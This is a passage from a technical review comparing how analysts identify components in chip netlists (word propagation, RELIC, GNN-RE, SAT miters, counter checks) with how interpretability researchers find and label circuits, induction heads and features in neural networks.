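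A successful check proves that the bits travel together under that control setting, but not that they formed a word to begin with. If the starting group is wrong, the error may spread with it. The software sets only three control wires at a time, so it can miss a transfer that depends on four.

Known words are natural places to cut the netlist. Subramanyan and colleagues take the largest block of gates between two input words and an output word as a candidate module. Any other wires entering the block are possible control inputs.

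### Where hardware cuts go wrong

Sometimes a component has no correct boundary, because synthesis software that optimises across modules can leave one gate serving two of them. FPGAs make this worse because they build logic from lookup tables, small memories that can each replace several gates. In *Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information*, Nathamuni-Venkatesan, Narayanan and colleagues (2023) warn that the original structure can be nearly lost in these tables. Karadağ and colleagues point out that some published methods were tested only on netlists without merging across modules, which makes the task unrealistically easy.

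Nathamuni-Venkatesan and colleagues tried to recover the groups from the positions of elements on the FPGA. Albartus and colleagues had expected position to be a much less reliable clue on FPGAs than on custom chips. Using position raised the average NMI from 0.48 to about 0.74, but the result was still poor. On a small RISC-V processor, only about a third of the pairs of elements that the method grouped together belonged together.

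Chips also contain buffers, which pass a signal on unchanged, usually for electrical reasons. A cut can run on either side of a buffer without changing what the part computes, so ten buffers along a boundary allow 1,024 versions of the same module. Subramanyan and colleagues met this problem in a large commercial-style chip, where the software proposed many equivalent modules with slightly different boundaries. Removing buffers, delays and similar redundant elements reduced the logic from 375,090 elements to 168,730. Even then their slowest analyses could not finish, so they divided the chip with the help of its datasheet, which listed seven cores. Each core had its own reset input, and tracing these inputs assigned about 95% of the gates to a core, with only 176 gates in more than one. (Choosing among candidates that still overlap is a separate problem.)

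Feedback causes a different kind of failure. Analysts search for controllers by looking for loops among the flip-flops, since a controller's state feeds back into itself, but counters have such loops too. In a processor, the datapath's results also help determine what the controller does next, which can join nearly all the flip-flops into one large loop. *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware* notes that the loop test then finds no data registers. According to Karadağ and colleagues, real designs often have this structure.

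### Choosing a unit in a neural network

A neural network's architecture provides some ready-made units, but they often don't match the network's functions. Many neurons and attention heads are polysemantic. Sharkey and colleagues conclude from experiments that edited layers that layers are too coarse. Some representations also seem to be spread over several heads or layers.

If the superposition hypothesis is right, no way of dividing up the neurons will separate the features. Suppose a network has two neurons and stores three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5. Setting negative values to zero removes this interference, so two neurons can handle three features if only one is active at a time. When two are active, each reads as 0.5. At least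 one neuron helps represent several features, and at least one feature is spread across both neurons.

Sparse autoencoders look for the directions themselves, but the features they find depend partly on the autoencoder's size and training text. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several, and in the extreme case it could assign a feature to every example. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had one. The features also leave out a good deal. When researchers replaced activity in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Some features need more than one dimension. The unit then has to be a subspace, a set of directions taken together,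 and someone has to decide how many dimensions to include.

Neurons may still be useful units for some purposes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of plain neurons can be small. This is compatible with superposition, since a neuron can have one clear role in one task and other roles elsewhere.

### Searching for neural circuits

Automated searches for neural circuits usually take the units as given and look for a small set of them that is enough for a task. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, searches two Qwen3 language models for sets of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, one block per layer. It leaves the chosen units unchanged and replaces the activity of all the others with their activity on a different prompt. It accepts a set if the model's predictions move at least 80% of the way back to the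 original ones from where they are when every unit is altered. It then removes units until removing any one more would make the set fail. A different set, perhaps a smaller one, might still pass the same test. Because the units are fixed in advance, the search also cannot show that only part of a head belongs to the neural circuit.

A common measure of whether a set is enough is faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

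Here m is a measure of performance, M is the intact model, C is the model with everything outside the neural circuit held at its average activity, and ∅ is the model with everything held at its average. A perfect neural circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Researchers also test completeness by ablating only the neural circuit. If the boundary includes everything that matters, performance should fall as far as if they had ablated the whole model.

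A neural circuit can reproduce a model's prediction without being the only part of the model that supports it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) examines 16 prompts in the style of children's stories, allowing up to 20 neurons for each. In 14 cases, these neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability the model gave the right next word. Ablating them cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. For some prompts, much of the probability remained, which suggests that other pathways supported the same word.

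Some of these pathways may be backup components, which contribute little until another component fails. Suppose head A normally supplies an answer and head B supplies it only when A does not. A search for a sufficient set will stop at A and miss B. Ablating A changes little because B takes over, and ablating B changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one head at a time may conclude that neither matters. Chips contain duplicate logic too, but it is easier to handle. DANA merges gates that compute the same function from the same wires before it begins its analysis, whereas a backup head need not be an exact copy of the head it replaces.

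The type of ablation also affects the result. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a neural circuit for refusing harmful requests. Under a mild intervention, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between refusing and complying, but under a harsher one, the same components pushed the model towards complying. Anyone who reports a boundary should therefore say which intervention supports it.

### Networks trained with few connections

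In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make boundaries easier to find by changing how they trained the network. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, which left only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

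The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices in Python code, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that kept the error below a chosen level while all other nodes were held at their average activity. A node could be a neuron or a single channel through which the model reads or writes information. The neural circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating these nodes severely damaged performance, so they were necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

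The neural circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes double from single. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the place where the string should close. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them. The circuit's boundary therefore covers what these components do in this task and may leave out their other functions.

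Another neural circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, even in the complete model, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same ones. This is better evidence for the circuit's boundary than its small size is, because the prediction was about inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. However, the researchers merged some apparently redundant nodes by hand to get this circuit, and they warn that such merging can hide superposition.

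These are simple tasks, and Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider weight-sparse models too inefficient to ever compete with the most capable ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights and finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. But one weight can take part in many neural circuits and contribute differently to each.

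Sparse wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that removing weights from an image-recognition transformer made its wiring more modular but not its computation. In one comparison, the circuits for 20 image classes took up 19.8% of the nodes in the original model and about one percentage point more after 70% of the weights were removed. This counts against applying graph clustering's assumption that modular wiring reflects separate functions to neural networks. It doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who used far sparser models and imposed the sparsity during training.

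### Boundary checks with and without a designer

None of these works compares boundary checks in chips and neural networks, so what follows is inference. DANA's rule about shared neighbours would be almost useless for finding groups in an ordinary transformer, because nearly every neuron in a layer has the same incoming and outgoing connections. The rule might find real groups in a weight-sparse transformer, where the neighbours differ. DANA's voting could be easier to adapt. Researchers could run several discovery methods and keep the components that most of them find, although methods with a shared bias would make the same mistake.

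Activation patching is a partial counterpart to word propagation. It can show that a value passes from one component to another, as the type of quotation mark does in Gao and colleagues' example. But patching covers only the inputs researchers try, whereas a simulation with D covers every value of the word.

Other hardware checks depend on someone having designed the modules. Expected register widths come from datasheets, separate reset inputs exist because engineers wanted to restart each core independently, and NMI and purity need the original registers for comparison. A trained network usually has no equivalent design. Faithfulness and completeness can be measured without one, but many different boundaries can score well on them.

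An analyst can also list every wire that enters a subcircuit and be certain that nothing else affects its output. The same list for a neuron in an ordinary network includes thousands of connections, most of which have some effect. Researchers shorten the list by holding most of the inputs at their average, so the boundary they report depends partly on which influences they decide to ignore.

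## Proposing a label from structure

Once an analyst has drawn a boundary around some gates, the quickest way to find a name for them is to look at their wiring. Engineers have used the same few arithmetic and storage units for decades, and most have a recognisable wiring pattern. But two subcircuits can share a pattern and do different jobs, or do the same job with wiring that looks nothing alike.

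### Patterns an analyst looks for

In a shift register, each flip-flop takes its next value from the one before it, so the bits move one place on every clock tick. An analyst who draws only the flip-flops, with an arrow wherever one affects another, gets a chain.

In a binary counter, the dependencies between flip-flops instead form a triangle when listed with one row per flip-flop. The lowest bit flips on every tick, and each higher bit flips only when all the bits below it are 1, as when 011 becomes 100. The lowest flip-flop therefore depends only on itself, the next on itself and the lowest, and so on up to the eighth, which depends on all eight.

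Adders contain no flip-flops. Each bit position of a simple adder has two XOR gates, which combine two input bits and a carry into a sum bit, and a few more gates that produce the carry for the next position. To find an adder, an analyst looks for repeated copies of this group of gates, linked by a carry wire.

All three patterns have lookalikes. A register that adds 3 to itself on every tick has the same triangle as a counter. A chain of flip-flops may only delay a signal, and a subtractor is an adder with one of its inputs inverted. Software by Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues recovers counters, adders, subtractors and register files without manual help, but for counters it uses the triangle only to decide where to attempt a proof.

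### Matching the wiring exactly

The strictest structural method searches the netlist for an exact copy of a known pattern, matching every element and connection. This is the subgraph isomorphism problem. No known method solves it quickly for all graphs, but Azriel and colleagues note that circuits have enough structure to make efficient searches possible.

SubGemini is a program that finds logic gates in a netlist of transistors. It treats transistors and wires as points in a graph, and labels each transistor with its type and each wire with its number of connections. These labels rule out most places where a given gate could be. For instance, a two-input NAND gate usually has two n-type transistors in series, and the wire between them connects to nothing else. A search can start from each such wire and work outwards, comparing its neighbours with those in the gate, until it has matched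 all four transistors or found a difference.

Exact search works well for gates because a manufacturer builds each type in only a few ways, but larger modules vary much more. *Graph Neural Network based Netlist Operator Detection under Circuit Rewriting* (Zhao and Shamsi, 2022) gives the example of eight XOR gates that combine two 8-bit words. Synthesis software can replace four of them with XNOR gates, which give the opposite output, and add an inverter to one input of each. The subcircuit still computes the same function, but an exact search may now report a 4-bit XOR and a 4-bit XNOR. If the software then merges the inverters into the surrounding gates, the search may fail to match those gates too. *Functional Matching of Logic Subgraphs* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same weakness and proposes searching for the function instead of the wiring.

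### One function, two netlists

Circuits with the same function can be wired differently. The circuits c499 and c1355, from the ISCAS-85 benchmark set that researchers have shared since 1985, both take 32 data bits, 8 check bits and a control signal, and output the data with any single-bit error corrected. But c1355 has four NAND gates wherever c499 has an XOR gate, plus 32 buffers that don't change the logic.

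| Gate type | c499 | c1355 |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 104 | 0 |
| NAND | 0 | 416 |
| AND | 56 | 56 |
| OR | 2 | 2 |
| Inverter | 40 | 40 |
| Buffer | 0 | 32 |
| Total | 202 | 546 |

A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Four of them produce the XOR of a and b as follows:

p = NAND(a, b), q = NAND(a, p), r = NAND(b, p), output = NAND(q, r)

If a is 1 and b is 0, then p is 1, q is 0 and r is 1, so the output is 1. If both inputs are 1, then p is 0 and q and r are 1, so the output is 0. If both inputs are 0, then p, q and r are all 1, so the output is 0.

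Error correction depends on checking whether groups of bits contain an odd number of 1s, and trees of XOR gates perform this check. Searching for such trees is therefore a sensible way to look for an error corrector, but it would find nothing in c1355. Comparing the proportions of gate types wouldn't help either, since about half of the gates in c499 are XOR and about three quarters of those in c1355 are NAND.

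Some tools first translate every netlist into AND gates, OR gates and inverters. This makes an XOR gate and its four-NAND equivalent more similar, but not identical. The XOR gate becomes "a and not b, or b and not a", while the four NAND gates become "a and (not a or not b), or b and (not a or not b)". These expressions are logically equal, but proving it takes a step of algebra that a comparison of wiring doesn't include. An analyst could add the four-NAND pattern to the library, but would then need entries for all the other ways software can rearrange an XOR.

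### Accepting approximate matches

Approximate methods tolerate some of this variation, as well as mistakes in the netlist. Baehr, Bernardini and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning and Structural Characteristics for Reverse Engineering*, point out that formal checks don't tolerate such mistakes, because a single wrongly recovered gate can make a subcircuit differ from its reference function. A formal check can therefore reject a correct label.

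One method describes each subcircuit by summary features, such as the proportions of gate types, the density of the wiring, and the number of gates that strongly affect the flow of data. It then gives an unknown subcircuit the label of the known designs with the most similar features. Azriel and colleagues describe work in which Fyrbiak and colleagues compared the circuit graphs directly. One measure in that work estimates edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another. The results were promising for circuits of a few thousand gates, but the software only produced candidates for a person to investigate.

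RELIC compares parts of the same netlist with each other, so it doesn't need a library. Meade, Jin and colleagues, in *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security*, designed it to separate the flip-flops of controllers from those that hold data. The flip-flops that hold a 32-bit data word usually receive their values through similar sets of gates, called fan-in cones, with one cone for each flip-flop. A controller's flip-flop is more likely to have a cone unlike any other.

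RELIC first translates the netlist into AND gates, OR gates and inverters and merges gates where it can. To compare two flip-flops, it starts with the gates that feed them and works backwards. Gates of different types have a similarity of 0. For gates of the same type, RELIC compares every input of one with every input of the other in the same way. It then pairs up as many sufficiently similar inputs as possible, using each input only once, and divides the number of pairs by the larger gate's number of inputs. If a gate with three inputs and a gate with two have two such pairs, their similarity is 2/3. The procedure stops at a set depth, where it compares only the numbers of inputs. Flip-flops that resemble no others become candidates for control logic.

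Meade and colleagues report that RELIC found all the control flip-flops in their four main test designs, with an overall accuracy between 79.6% and 100%. The lowest figure was for a small serial interface with 59 flip-flops, where RELIC labelled about a third of the flip-flops as control although only about a tenth were. Labelling every flip-flop in that design as data would have been about 90% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure when one kind of flip-flop is rare. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the design, which consists of two independent modules, and suggest verifying RELIC's findings with functional testing.

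A later version, fastRELIC, makes fewer comparisons and runs up to 100 times faster. On designs of 4,000 to 50,000 gates, its accuracy ranged from 23.53% to 100%. Azriel and colleagues warn that both versions depend heavily on settings the user chooses, and an analyst with an unknown chip has no direct way to tell whether they are good. *RELIC-GNN* (2025), which uses a neural network for the same task, reports finding every control flip-flop, with an average accuracy of 88.37%. Its average precision was only 30.49%, so on average about seven in ten of the flip-flops it flagged were not control logic.

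### Learning the patterns from examples

*A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) describes a shift from manual and structural analysis towards graph theory and machine learning. An influential example is *GNN-RE* (Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021), which uses a graph neural network. The network gives each gate a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list with information from neighbouring gates.

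A gate's list initially records how many of the design's inputs and outputs the gate connects to, how many wires enter and leave it, and how many gates of each type are within two steps. After several rounds of updates, the network labels the gate as part of an adder, a subtractor, a multiplier, a comparator or control logic. Because it labels every gate, the network identifies the components and their boundaries at the same time.

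Alrahis and colleagues generated most of their data themselves. Their largest dataset has 37 designs with 104,727 gates, of which they kept 6,538 for testing. The network's average accuracy across their experiments was 98.82%. When tested on a kind of adder that was missing from its training data, it labelled 87.28% of the gates correctly, whereas an exact library search would probably have found nothing.

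The network's mistakes suggest that it had learned to recognise what the inside of an adder usually looks like, not to check whether a circuit adds. Of all the misclassified gates, 40% were multiplier gates labelled as adder gates, and another 18% were adder gates labelled as multiplier gates. Multipliers contain a lot of addition, and the two modules have a similar mix of gates, with about a quarter NAND gates and about a fifth inverters. Comparators have a more distinctive mix, and the network never labelled their gates as multiplier gates.

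High overall accuracy can hide weaker results for small modules such as adders, which usually have far fewer gates than multipliers of the same width. In one dataset, overall accuracy was 97.75%, but 11% of the gates labelled "adder" belonged to something else. Labels for whole modules are more robust if the boundary is already known, because each module can take the most common label among its gates. In c6288, a 16-bit multiplier from ISCAS-85, 89% of the gates were labelled "multiplier" and 11% "adder".

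A more serious objection is that the test netlists may have lacked gates shared between modules. Training requires knowing which module each gate came from, but a gate shared between an adder and a comparator has no single correct label. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026), which builds on GNN-RE, identifies each gate's module by preserving the module boundaries during initial synthesis and flattening the design only afterwards. Zhao and Shamsi similarly describe GNN-RE's own training examples as keeping track of each gate's original operator. Karadağ and colleagues object to tests without shared gates, and their objection seems to apply to GNN-RE's accuracy figures.

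Zhao and Shamsi tested a related weakness. They generated 2,590 designs, trained a graph neural network on them with features adapted from GNN-RE, and then rewrote some of the gates without changing what the designs computed. For example, they replaced an AND gate with a NOR gate and inverted both its inputs. Accuracy fell from 90% on the original designs to 81% after they rewrote a tenth of the gates, and to 42% after they rewrote nine tenths. Random guessing among the six types would score about 17%.

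The network then also received some information about function: the probability that each wire carries a 1 when the inputs are random. An AND gate with two independent random inputs outputs 1 a quarter of the time, and so does its rewritten version. Accuracy was now 87% after rewriting a tenth of the gates and 49% after rewriting nine tenths. Training on rewritten examples also helped. Even a crude functional feature made the structural method more reliable, but it was far from enough when most of the wiring had changed.

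### Names and part markings

Some netlists already contain labels in the form of wire names. In *ISCAS High-Level Models*, Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes reconstructed the high-level design of every ISCAS-85 circuit from its gates. According to Azriel and colleagues, they looked for standard modules from manufacturers' databooks, searched for repeats of subcircuits they had already identified, and traced shared buses and control signals. They also used the original wire names, which the benchmark files had kept. Correct names save a lot of work, but a method that relies on them in tests will perform better there than on a finished chip, which doesn't carry them.

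An analyst has more help with circuit boards, because many chips carry a printed part number that leads to a datasheet. The datasheet explains what the chip does and what each pin is for, so the analyst gets the functional label and much of the mapping without studying the gates.

The printing can be false, however, because counterfeiters sand the surface of old or cheap chips and print new part numbers on them. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported on 16 electronic parts it had bought online through a fictitious company. None was legitimate, and four came from sellers who had accepted orders for part numbers that did not exist.

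A chip's marking can also be wrong about the design but roughly right about the function. In 2014 Zeptobars, which photographs the insides of chips, opened a counterfeit FT232RL, a popular chip that connects serial devices to USB. The counterfeit had a different design, apparently a general-purpose microcontroller programmed to imitate the real chip. A basic functional test would have supported the label "USB-to-serial converter", but not shown that the chip matched the rest of the datasheet or came from the named manufacturer.

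Neural network weight files also contain names, but a typical name gives only a part's position, such as the attention weights of layer 5, without suggesting what the part has learned to do.

### Recognising an induction head

Interpretability researchers therefore have to propose labels from weights, activity or resemblance to something they have seen before. Induction heads are the best-known example. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described them in small transformers that had attention heads but no MLP neurons.

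Their mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The first head attends from each token to the one before it, so in the earlier example of "Ilse Varga" it records at "Varga" that the previous token was "Ilse". At the second "Ilse", the later head attends to the position with that record, which is "Varga".

Part of this is visible in the weights. Multiplying the right weight matrices shows how strongly the later head can respond to what the earlier one writes. Another product gives a table of how attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token. If the head copies, attending to a token should usually raise that token's score. The table can have billions of entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised it by its eigenvalues and took positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying.

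They acknowledged that this sign isn't conclusive, and a two-token table shows why. Suppose attending to A changes the scores of A and B by −1 and +2, and attending to B changes them by −3 and +4. The table's eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to A makes A less likely. The eigenvalues are a structural hint, much like the proportion of NAND gates in a subcircuit.

Most researchers now use a simpler test from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). They feed the model a string of random tokens followed by the same string. During the repeat, they measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current one the first time. The tokens are random so that the model can't use its knowledge of language to predict them. A high score shows where the head attends on these artificial strings, and a separate score measures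 whether the head makes the token it attends to a more likely prediction.

The second score matters because some heads attend to the token an induction head would, but lower its probability instead of raising it. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one such head in GPT-2 small. When the model is about to predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and makes the word less likely. On repeated text, heads of this type can have nearly the same attention pattern as an induction head, so a researcher who relied on the pattern alone would mislabel them.

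### What later work found about induction heads

Olsson and colleagues also suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from its prompt. Their evidence was causal for small models without ordinary neurons but mostly correlational for large ones. Identifying a head as an induction head doesn't establish this larger claim, just as finding a counter in a chip doesn't show what the chip uses it for.

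Later experiments support part of it. In 2024 Crosbie and Shutova ablated the heads with the highest induction scores in two larger models, Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B. Removing even a small share of them reduced performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, so these heads were important for tasks that resemble induction.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose activity represents the task shown by the examples in a prompt, such as translating a word or giving its opposite. Across 12 language models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Some heads belonged to both groups, which helps explain why induction heads had seemed so important. Many function vector heads had also started out as induction heads and changed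 during training, so a label that was right at one point could be wrong later.

Feucht and colleagues' *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. Ablating the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. The label "induction head" is still useful, but it covers several functions, and a high score on random strings doesn't show which of them a head performs on ordinary text.

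### Why there is no library of neural designs

Chip analysts can build a library because engineers have published designs for adders and counters, and software can generate many variants whose function is known in advance. Researchers found induction heads in trained models, and nobody had designed them beforehand. An entry in a neural library would therefore usually be someone's interpretation of a component in a particular model. If that interpretation was wrong, matching a new component to it could repeat the mistake.

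Comparing wiring is also harder in neural networks. In many transformers, rotating the list of numbers that the layers share and adjusting the weights to compensate changes almost every individual weight but none of the model's outputs. A direct comparison of weights could therefore fail even on two versions of the same model, a more extreme case than c499 and c1355.

Training can also produce mechanisms that really are different. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. They report that modest changes to the architecture and training settings produced different algorithms. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, but one adds their angles and the other averages their positions. A library with only the first algorithm could miss a network that solves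 the task with the second.

Still, some patterns recur. In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported that several well-known image-recognition networks contained neurons that detect curves. Within one network, these neurons often form a family with similar weights rotated to different angles. Researchers can therefore compare the members of a family, much as RELIC compares the flip-flops of a word, though this parallel is an inference. Induction heads also appear in language models of very different sizes. In 2024 Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithms for several simple tasks stayed much the same during the training of the Pythia models, even when different attention heads came to perform parts of the computation.

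These examples cover a small part of a network. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random initial weights. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same text. The rest may still represent common features in combinations that a comparison of single neurons can't detect, but a library of individual neurons would leave most of a new model without a proposed label.

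## Proving that a subcircuit computes the named function

An analyst can test a label proposed from wiring by ignoring the wiring and comparing what the subcircuit computes with what the named function computes, which is called functional identification. If there are only a few input bits, software can compare the two for every combination of values. A unit that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion combinations, so the analyst needs a proof that covers them all without checking each one.

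### Complete truth tables

Subramanyan and colleagues start with single wires. For each wire, their software looks for cuts, which are small sets of earlier wires whose values completely determine that wire's value. The two inputs of a gate are a cut for its output, and replacing either input with one of its own cuts gives another cut further back. The software keeps every cut of up to six wires, an average of 15 to 35 per gate. Raising the six-wire limit would greatly increase that number.

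A cut of six wires has a truth table of only 64 rows, so software can compute every row. Comparing truth tables also removes the difficulty with c499 and c1355, the two error correctors with different gates. When four NAND gates replace an XOR gate with inputs a and b, those inputs are a cut for the last NAND gate. Its truth table over that cut is the same as the XOR gate's, so the two match even though the circuits use different gates.

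The comparison must also allow for any order of the inputs. If adjacent letters mean AND and a plus sign means OR, "ab + c" and "bc + a" are the same function with the wires renamed. Six wires have 720 possible orders. Software can avoid trying them all for each comparison by first putting every table into a standard order. Two functions then match if and only if their standard tables are identical.

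The carry in an adder shows why every row of the truth table matters. Each position of an adder combines a, b and an incoming carry c, and the outgoing carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1, which is ab + bc + ca. If the wire an analyst is examining actually computes ab + ac, it differs from the carry in only one of the eight rows, where a is 0 and b and c are both 1.

| a | b | c | ab + bc + ca | ab + ac |
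|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The functions differ in one of eight rows. Reordering the wires can't make them match, because the carry function is 1 in four rows and the other is 1 in only three. Someone who tests four different rows at random will miss the difference half the time, since 35 of the 70 ways to choose four rows leave out the row where the functions differ.

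After identifying the one-bit pieces, the software looks for known connection patterns among them, such as carry functions that each feed the next. If every position computes the right sum and carry and the chain is complete, the whole group adds correctly, whatever its width. Subramanyan and colleagues found 37 adders and subtractors this way in a floating-point unit. The method can miss units whose repeated pieces have more than six inputs or don't form a regular pattern.

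### Checking a suspected counter

A counter has memory, so the analyst checks the function that computes each flip-flop's next value from the current values. The candidates come from the triangle of dependencies described earlier. The check is difficult because a real counter usually has other inputs, which may come from complicated logic elsewhere in the chip. Subramanyan and colleagues allow for three: r resets the counter to 0, e enables counting, and s sets the bits to 1. The analyst doesn't need to know what these signals are, but they must be the same for every bit.

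An enabled bit of an up counter flips when all the lower bits are 1 and otherwise keeps its value. This gives four cases.

| Lower bits | This bit now | This bit next |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 0 | (not r and e) or s |
| All 1 | 1 | (not r and not e) or s |
| Not all 1 | 1 | not r, or s |
| Not all 1 | 0 | s |

In the first case, for example, the bit becomes 1 if the counter is enabled and not being reset, or if s forces it to 1. In the third, the bit stays 1 whether or not the counter is enabled, so e drops out. None of the formulas mentions the bit's position. The software can therefore take the gates that compute each bit's next value, fix the current values as in one of the cases, and ask a solver whether what remains is the same function for every bit. (The lowest bit has no lower bits, so only the first two cases apply to it.)

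The published check uses the first three cases. Subramanyan and colleagues describe it as a way to reject candidates: if the functions differ between bits, the flip-flops are not a counter. Passing the check does not prove that they are one. For example, suppose the low flip-flop of a pair always flips and the high one takes the NAND of both current values. The pair has the triangular pattern of dependencies expected of a counter and satisfies all three conditions, with both bits giving 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. But it alternates between 0 and 3 instead of counting.

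The formulas require the result in the third case to be the OR of the first two results, and the result in the fourth to be their AND. In the example, the first two results are 1 and 0, so the fourth should be 0, but the NAND gate gives 1 and the candidate fails the check. A candidate that also meets these two requirements behaves exactly like the counter in the table. Because the check covers every current state, a proof for a single clock tick is enough for any number of ticks.

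The check also uses a narrow definition of a counter. A counter that returns to 0 after 9 would fail at the wiring stage because its low bits depend on its high bits.

For some labels, the software checks a list of properties instead of a formula. To confirm a decoder, which turns a number into a signal on one of several wires, it proves that each output can be 1 and that no two outputs are ever 1 together. For a memory's read logic, it proves that every address connects exactly one stored bit to the output and that every stored bit has an address. These proofs don't determine the order of the bits, so an analyst may know that 32 flip-flops form a memory word without knowing which holds the lowest bit.

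### Miters and satisfiability solvers

For larger modules, engineers build a comparison circuit called a miter. It feeds the same inputs to the unknown subcircuit and the reference circuit, compares each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, and combines the results into a single output with OR gates. That output is 1 exactly when the two circuits disagree, so they are equivalent if no input makes it 1.

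A satisfiability (SAT) solver can search for such an input. It receives the miter as a long list of simple conditions. For an AND gate, one condition is that the first input is 1 or the output is 0. The solver assigns a trial value to a wire and works out what must follow. If this leads to a contradiction, it goes back and adds a condition that excludes the combination of values that caused it. One added condition can eliminate billions of inputs at once, so a solver can sometimes cover more cases than any computer could try individually.

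For the carry function and its near miss, the solver would return a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, which anyone can check by hand. If the solver reports that no solution exists, the circuits agree on every input. It may also run out of time, so *RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records three outcomes, "equivalent", "not equivalent" and "unknown", and counts a timeout as unknown.

### Units that do different things in different modes

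When control inputs, also called side inputs, select a subcircuit's operation, a label holds only under a particular setting of those inputs. An ordinary SAT solver can't search for that setting directly. Given a query for a setting and data on which the subcircuit agrees with an adder, it could return the subtraction setting with the numbers 5 and 0, since 5 − 0 and 5 + 0 are equal. A quantified solver can search for a setting under which the subcircuit agrees with an adder for all data.

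Subramanyan and colleagues used such a solver on a version of the 8051 microcontroller and found its 8-bit arithmetic unit, which adds, subtracts, rotates and negates. Each operation has its own setting of the side inputs, so searching for repeated one-bit pieces could not have identified the unit. The researchers had help from the processor's instruction set, from which they learned which operations to look for and how wide the words should be.

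*Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists* (Narayanan, Nathamuni Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) adapted the check to FPGAs. The adapted check finds the operation code, the side-input setting that selects each operation. The tool automatically identified the arithmetic unit of a simple 8-bit processor. In two larger processors, it drew boundaries that did not resemble an arithmetic unit's and recognised few operations. When the researchers supplied the correct boundary, the solver could identify the functions.

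### One solver proposes, another objects

The order of the wires may also be unknown. Gascón and colleagues use two solvers to search for the order and the control setting. One proposes a complete mapping, and the other looks for data on which that mapping gives a wrong output. Every later proposal must give the correct output on all the counterexamples found so far.

Their comparator from earlier is a small example. It tests whether the word i<sub>1</sub>i<sub>2</sub> is greater than i<sub>3</sub>i<sub>4</sub> when c = 0, and greater than or equal to i<sub>3</sub>i<sub>4</sub> when c = 1. Suppose an analyst wants to match "greater than or equal" and knows which wires form each word, but not which wire in each is the high bit or what c should be. There are eight possible mappings, and the search might go like this.

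| Proposal | Counterexample | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0, with i<sub>1</sub> and i<sub>3</sub> high | All data wires 0: the output is 0 but should be 1 | All four mappings with c = 0 |
| c = 1, with i<sub>2</sub> and i<sub>3</sub> high | Only i<sub>2</sub> and i<sub>3</sub> are 1: the output is 0 but should be 1 | All three wrong orders with c = 1 |
| c = 1, with i<sub>1</sub> and i<sub>3</sub> high | None exists | Nothing, so the match holds |

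Reordering the wires makes no difference when they are all 0, so the first counterexample excludes every mapping with c = 0. Two counterexamples eliminate seven mappings. If the proposing solver had run out of mappings, the analyst would know that the label was wrong under every order and setting.

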